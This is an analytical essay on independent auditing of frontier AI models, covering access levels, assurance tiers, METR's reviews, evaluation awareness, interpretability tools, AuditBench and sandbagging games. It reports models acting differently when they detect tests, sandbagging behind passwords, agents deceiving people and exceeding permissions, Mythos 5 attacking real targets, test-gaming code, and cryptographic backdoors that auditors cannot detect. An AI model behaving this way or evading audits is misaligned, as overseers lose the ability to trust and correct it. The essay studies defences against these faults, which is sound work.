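As far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had involved almost only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could not support the conclusions people wanted to draw from them. One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but even thousands of harmless answers are weak evidence of how it will respond to inputs unlike those tested. This evidence is weakest for rare faults like backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the input.

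Black-box testing also doesn't show which part of a system produced a response. When Heron 2 refuses a question, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked an answer the model had already written. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief won't be running the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

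The evidence for white-box methods comes partly from attackers. They developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by using white-box methods on models with public weights, then found that the same inputs worked on the secret models. Other researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor with only black-box access may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

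White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is harder to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Sample conversations could only suggest that it doesn't. But if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have no information on which to base the adjustment. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

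Their case for outside-the-box access is simpler, and I think stronger.

Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that nobody had noticed. No set of test questions would have traced a model's behaviour to that material. Records of how staff built the model show where they took shortcuts, and the company's own test results let an auditor concentrate on what the company did not test.

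Companies object that deeper access could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities, and that contracts and professional penalties already restrain financial auditors. AI auditors could work on site, or through an interface that never releases the weights. They could also develop tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, because rival AI companies regularly try to recruit them.

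In 2021, Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but that argument does not apply to weights or training records.

### The case for starting with it

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained structure and the finished model. The same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on choices made later, and the same is true of the procedure and the structure. Only the finished model provides evidence about the system that people will use. For example,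 Heron 2's records might show that staff deleted every paper on dangerous pathogens, but the model might still have learned the material from textbooks.

Of the ways to give an auditor access to the finished model, Cen and Alur favour starting with black-box testing because it exposes the fewest secrets and costs the least to repeat. An auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and can reuse a test after the developer changes the model's design. They contrast this with auditing a company's human recruiters, who would have to score piles of invented applications and could hide their prejudices as they did it. They write that a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

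That guarantee now looks doubtful. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, so an auditor would have trouble noticing the change in behaviour.

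Cen and Alur do not claim that black-box access is always enough. It cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Around 2017, Facebook began weighting emotional "reactions" five times as heavily as "likes" in its news feed, which spread posts that made people angry. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the training objective might have questioned the weighting sooner.

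To decide when an auditor needs more access, they treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor presumes one answer and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The choice of presumption can reverse the verdict. Suppose a rule allows harmful answers to at most one question in 1,000, and an auditor asks 600 questions and gets no harmful answers. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, the model passes, because nothing contradicts the presumption. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to show that a non-compliant model would be unlikely to do so well. The company hasn't shown this, because by the earlier calculation a model just over the limit would give 600 harmless answers about 55% of the time. It would need about 3,000 harmless answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

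The presumption also affects how much evidence a company wants to hand over, because providing more helps the company only if it fails by default. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires "statistically significant" bias audits but does not state the presumption, so Cen and Alur think it may encourage employers to release as little data as they can.

Both papers accept that some audits need more than black-box access, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur want a reason for each addition and think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Their view seems right for claims about rates, such as how often a hiring tool selects women, because an auditor can estimate these by sampling. It is a poor fit for claims that something never happens and for claims about the past. Heron 2's card contains all three kinds of claim, so its auditor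 should work out what evidence would refute each one and ask for the access needed to look for it.

### Accurate audits that mislead

Even with suitable access, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about the thing examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it. The paper is far more specific about what an audit should involve than the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which also had Miles Brundage as its first author.

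*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines only a company's most visible or best-behaved model. Companies keep many others, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could confirm every claim about Heron 2 on its card and never learn that the company's engineers use a stronger model.

*Configuration drift* makes a correct audit result outdated. Within days of the audit, the company may change the risk by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some users' questions to a different model.

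Safety can also be *non-compositional*, meaning that a system's safety does not always follow from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still cause harm inside a program that links many steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. An auditor who tests only the model would misjudge the risk in both cases.

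The last error, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured. Someone who steals the weights can run them without any of the safeguards the auditor judged effective.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions. They also want these auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

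### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits can cover everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; all training data; any system, process or decision | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections of facilities at short notice |
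| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; checks for sandbagging | Constant automated monitoring; interpretability research; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several separate audit teams; attempts to defeat the audit's own methods |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; selective reporting of tests; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
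| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Wholly new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
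| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Authors use slightly different names for the access types. For instance, auditors at AAL-1 see the model's output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box access.

For anyone relying on an audit, the most important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at the two lower levels can find errors but are unlikely to find deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A dishonest company could therefore pass either audit by keeping a hidden model out of the samples. These audits raise p, the chance of catching a lie in the earlier inequality, much less than they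 raise the chance of catching a mistake.

An audit's conclusion should state the limits the auditors worked under. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors had three weeks and only an interface to the model, and they found no evidence that it could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A press release that shortened this to "independent auditors found the model safe" would make a claim the audit doesn't support, because it omits the time limit, the restricted access and the specific risk tested.

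Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The date for AAL-2, which has now passed, also depended on investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting company secrets. Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, and that auditors struggled to find enough qualified people.

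### What reviewers have seen and found

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users. A few got models early or saw confidential material. Most reviews were one-off, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting anyone back.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, sometimes with access to internal documents and the models' written reasoning. They found safety problems that the developers then fixed before release. This is good evidence that early access is useful, because testers who start after release can only report faults that customers already face.

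OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including with detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company had the skill to test the other's models and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But OpenAI said that these were not full threat assessments. The tests measured how models tend to behave in invented situations, so they could not confirm what either company had written about its training or its internal models.

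METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went further into a company's records. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in training.

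One of the answers turned out to be wrong. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest. Anthropic apparently did not know enough about its own training until METR asked a specific question, which a reader of the published report could not have done.

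The same review shows how much even a well-informed auditor takes on trust. METR wanted to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but by the time it published it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It agreed that the risk was very low but doubted that Anthropic could rule out the model recognising its tests. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits, which seems fair given how much METR relied on what Anthropic told it.

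METR has also reviewed later Anthropic reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic provided for the March review, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

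In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had said only that it agreed, readers would have missed the most useful finding, that Anthropic's published argument did not support its claim.

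These reviews each began with a document about particular models, whereas METR's broadest assessment, in spring 2026, began with companies. *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or seem to have finished it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no egregious attempt by the agents to gain long-term power.

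This approach addresses portfolio blindness, and METR thinks periodic reviews of a company are more promising than reviews tied to each release. The assessment still relied on company statements for some facts, including that none of the four companies had intentionally trained its models' reasoning to look legible. As part of the assessment, a METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, and found weaknesses in the software that monitored its AI agents.

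In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further and placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Krywko quotes several doubts, including that auditors who share an office with staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR's experience partly supports him, because the correction about training pressure came from an exchange with staff. But METR knew what to ask only because it had already seen the company's written answers.

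### The access that Heron 2 needs

Heron 2's card relies on five sub-claims, and the descriptions of the four access levels imply the minimum level an auditor needs to check each one. That minimum depends on whether the auditor wants to rule out an honest mistake or a deliberate lie.

| Sub-claim | To find a mistake | To find a lie | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Customers get the model that the developer tested | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-2 auditors compare the two models; constant monitoring makes a later switch harder to hide |
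| (b) The developer ran the tests as described | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | Auditors repeat a sample of tests at AAL-2 and can examine every record at AAL-3 |
| (c) The results show what the model can and will do | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-1 auditors may miss abilities that take skill to draw out; fine-tuning needs deeper access |
| (d) Training used 10²⁶ operations and left out the data named | AAL-2 for the operations, AAL-3 for the data | AAL-3 | A sample of the data can reveal a forbidden paper but cannot show that there are none |
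| (e) The company uses no other model of similar ability | AAL-2, in part | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Interviews may turn up a forgotten model; a hidden one calls for a full account of computing power |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. Training a rival to Heron 2 from scratch would take a lot of computing power, which AAL-3 auditors should notice. But the company could also make a more dangerous version of Heron 2 by fine-tuning away its refusals, which might take very little computing power. Auditors expect to find hidden training runs that small only at AAL-4.

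The card's main conclusion depends on all five sub-claims, so it needs the highest level that any of them needs. No auditor can yet offer that level. An AAL-2 auditor could still support the narrower statement that Heron 2, as sold on a given date, gave no useful help in the auditor's own tests, whether its filters were on or off. The auditor should add that nobody searched for other models, since readers may otherwise assume someone did.

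## Inspecting the model's internals

Sub-claim (c), that the results show what Heron 2 can and will do, may be false no matter how many questions an auditor asks the model. It may perform below its ability on a test (sandbagging), or it may recognise the test and behave better than it would with a customer. An auditor with access to the weights and activations can look for signs of either inside the model.

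### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

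The figure counts all runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whatever it concluded. It should also be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would be unable to behave differently in a real one.

A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI tests reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. An auditor searching the transcripts for remarks about testing would have found fewer from the newer model, even though it recognised tests more often.

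Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested doesn't work because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question "Does this look like a test?" itself reveals that someone is testing it. The paper proposes examining the model's internal representations instead.

Anthropic does something like this for its system cards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than AISI's, which may be why these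 percentages are so much lower.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Sub-claim (c) would be safe even if a model recognised every test, as long as it behaved the same when it wasn't being tested. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed, and newer models may differ from older ones.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line to the prompt, explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

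Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. These results may be compatible with peralice's study, because the extra line in that study came close to stating the objective.

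Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. Tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as in Hobbhahn's work, or less safe, as in OpenAI's, and auditors have no standard way to correct for this. cheema complains that Anthropic's card gives its 43% figure with little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

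Evaluators shouldn't excuse a model's actions because it believed it was in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. They found that the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

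### Reading and changing activations

The 2020 report on verifiable claims predicted that interpretability would be a key part of audits. It also warned that explanations can create unjustified trust if they don't reflect how a model reached its output. That warning still applies, because current interpretability tools produce results that look like explanations whether or not they are correct.

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations, written *a* here and often several thousand long. Interpretability tools read these numbers or change them.

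A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for deception, the auditor collects some texts in which a model is honest and others in which it is deceptive, and records the activations for each. The auditor then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score

w · a + b

high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. After checking the probe on fresh examples and choosing a threshold, the auditor runs it while the model answers the test questions.

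The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be deception. Even with a good probe, most flags can be false alarms when deception is rare. If a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers will be deceptive.

Probes are useful only to an auditor who already knows what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can suggest things the auditor hadn't thought of. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

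a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The *d*s are fixed directions, called features, and the *f*s measure how strongly each feature is present. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. Many features match something a person can name. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The auditor asks Heron 2 ordinary questions, lists the strongest features and looks for any that seem out of place, such as a feature for concealment in an answer about laboratory equipment. However, the features' labels may be wrong. The sum of the features also never matches the activations exactly, and the missing part could contain what the auditor is looking for.

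*Steering* changes the model's activations as it runs. To steer for honesty, an auditor records activations on pairs of honest and dishonest responses and averages the differences to get a vector *v*. The auditor then replaces the activation *a* with *a* + *αv* as the model answers, where *α* sets the strength, and compares the result with the normal answer. An auditor could similarly subtract a vector for evaluation awareness to see how Heron 2 behaves when it is less likely to suspect a test. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppressing awareness as one remedy, along with making tests resemble real use. But strange answers from a steered model may be caused by the steering itself.

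An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The auditor copies the activations from one point in Heron 2's answer and asks the oracle what they represent. This readout is the easiest to understand and perhaps also to overtrust, because the oracle, like any language model, can give fluent answers that are wrong. Asking the oracle the same question several times helps a little.

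The auditor should treat all these readouts as leads. If the features suggest that a model is biased against regulation, the next step is to ask it about particular laws and check whether the bias appears consistently in its answers.

### What AuditBench measured

Until recently, researchers could compare these tools on only a few models with known hidden faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by giving each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

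The researchers trained four copies of the model for each behaviour, varying the training in two ways. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess. In the lighter version of this training, the model imitated answers from which the confession had been removed. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions.

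The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent did 16 runs for each model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the target model's internals. In this tool, a helper model writes varied text openings, and the target continues them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Without the helper model, the technique did no better than plain chat.

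White-box tools helped on the easiest targets and did nothing or made things worse on the others:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points below plain chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Lighter | About 34%, with or without them | A modest gain |
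| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points below plain chat | At most 2.1 percentage points above plain chat |

The averages combine tools with very different results. Activation oracles and one form of steering each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

SAEs helped little on average but made a clear difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with plain chat and eight of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the SAE had made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example out of many comparisons,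 and the model was one of 12 they had used while designing their tools. Activation oracles did better than the SAE, succeeding in 14 runs, and two prompting tools succeeded in 15.

No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by using a prompting tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this.

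### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal the right evidence without improving the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without the helper model, the agent never tried the tool. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.

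The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. When given an impossible programming problem, one target wrote code that just returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Human auditors can presumably fail in the same ways, so anyone who reports that interpretability tools found nothing should say who used the tools, for how long, and which leads they followed. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might narrow the gap.

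Researchers planted the targets' behaviours with narrow training, which is known to leave readable traces in a model's activations. Faults that arise diffusely over months of ordinary training may be harder to find. All the main results come from one base model, and the agent may have reported real quirks of that model that nobody had planted. The scoring was also generous. An auditor who named ten possible faults would be of little use to a company, and because every target in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, the agent was never penalised for suspecting a model that had none.

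### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. In its main game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, three innocent and two that sandbagged. The sandbaggers did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that they still had the ability, each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The red team could also give any of the five models distracting habits that didn't affect their scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

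A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew was benign. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%, and back its accusations with evidence that the referee could follow.

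In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. It correctly judged only one of the five models, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked like real mistakes. The distracting habits also made the benign models look suspicious.

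Probes for deception did better than any black-box method, and correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests. But verbal habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The team had contradictory evidence and no reliable way to decide which evidence to believe.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, and the team caught the one it had missed. But training sometimes also raised the scores of benign models. The team finished with two correct judgements out of five, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

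After the answers were revealed, both teams tried further methods. SAEs, probes built specifically to detect sandbagging, and "fuzzing", which adds random noise inside the model, all showed some promise. But a method is much easier to get working when the researcher knows which models are sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of these would have won the game.

The result with a single correct answer is more useful for sub-claim (c) than the final score suggests. The card's conclusion depends on what the model can do, so Heron 2's auditor doesn't have to prove that the model was hiding anything. Whatever held the earlier score down, a score after training is a better guide to the model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which proved easier than detecting it.

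The auditor would need a correct answer from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks didn't work. For Heron 2, that means a correct answer about making biological weapons, which few auditors should have. The company would also have to permit fine-tuning. Models that sandbag because of a password may be easier to unlock than models that do it for their own reasons. The study can't provide a detection rate because it had one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game.

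### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Some hidden faults may be impossible for any tool to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that an auditor has no practical way to detect. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can then get the output they want by slightly changing any input.

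Their first construction defeats black-box testing. It turns any classifier *f* into a second version, *g*, that treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, *g* gives the output that the trainer wants. Otherwise, it gives the same output as *f*. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which *f* and *g* differ, and forgery is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. An auditor who could examine the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

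A second construction withstands white-box inspection too. Some simple networks have a first layer of random numbers that stays fixed, and training sets only the layer after it. An honest trainer draws the random numbers from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern along one secret direction and does everything else honestly. Even with all the weights and training data, an auditor could tell the two networks apart only by solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

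These theorems apply to a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose, so they don't imply that accidental faults are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box result only for simple networks with random features, not for large language models. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that are widely trusted but unproven. The white-box result also assumes that the trainer secretly chose the random numbers. An auditor could rule out this particular attack by verifying that the numbers came from a fair public source, but that requires access to the training process, not just the finished weights.

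An auditor who inspects a model's weights and finds no backdoor cannot, in general, prove that a determined developer didn't leave one.

### How much to expect of interpretability

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argues for interpretability as a means of verification. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet that the field would have a dependable scan within five to ten years.

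In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that current methods are too error-prone and leave too much of a model unexplained to detect deception reliably. A researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there was none or the tools missed it. More capable models might also learn to hide their thinking from the tools. Nanda didn't think black-box methods would be reliable either, and he wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

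AuditBench and the sandbagging games support Nanda's point about reliability, at least for the tools and models they tested. They also give reason to doubt how much his layers of checks would help, because a model that resists one check may well resist the others. On AuditBench's hardest targets, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none did much better. Three checks that each miss 30% of faults together miss only 2.7% if they are independent, but adding checks helps much less if they tend to miss the same faults.

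Amodei's longer deadline is still years away, but interpretability has already revealed things that transcripts did not. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability showed that a Mythos model was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no trace of this in the written reasoning an auditor would read.

The disagreement matters less when an auditor is trying to refute a claim than when they are trying to confirm one. Refuting a claim takes one finding that holds up when checked against the model's behaviour, and even an unreliable tool can help an auditor find it. Confirming that Heron 2 has no hidden ability would require a tool that rarely misses one. For now, interpretability is much more useful for challenging a system card than for certifying it.

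### Who does the inspecting

A company's published inspection of its own model is still a self-report. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The finding is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without the weights, the transcripts and the tools. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 also depends on a judge model and a cut-off that Anthropic chose, and cheema found the card's account of it confusing and incomplete.

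A card may also describe an outsider's work in the company's words. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings from testing were consistent with the company's own assessment. Readers should look for METR's account before relying on that statement, because METR has previously accepted an Anthropic conclusion while finding the published argument for it inadequate.

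AISI and Anthropic used a better arrangement for the Mythos 5 hacking incident. Each investigated it, and they published their reports on the same day, so readers can compare their findings.

A company could make its interpretability findings verifiable by stating in advance which tool, transcripts and cut-off it will use, then letting an outsider rerun the analysis on transcripts the outsider chooses. The auditor's skill also needs testing. An independent party could plant a fault in one copy of the model and a harmless quirk in another, then have the auditor examine both without saying which is which. If the auditor misses the planted fault, finding nothing in the real model means little, and if the auditor reports a fault in the harmless copy, any fault reported in the real model needs stronger evidence.

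Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in May that external evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The document proposes that evaluators use this access to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

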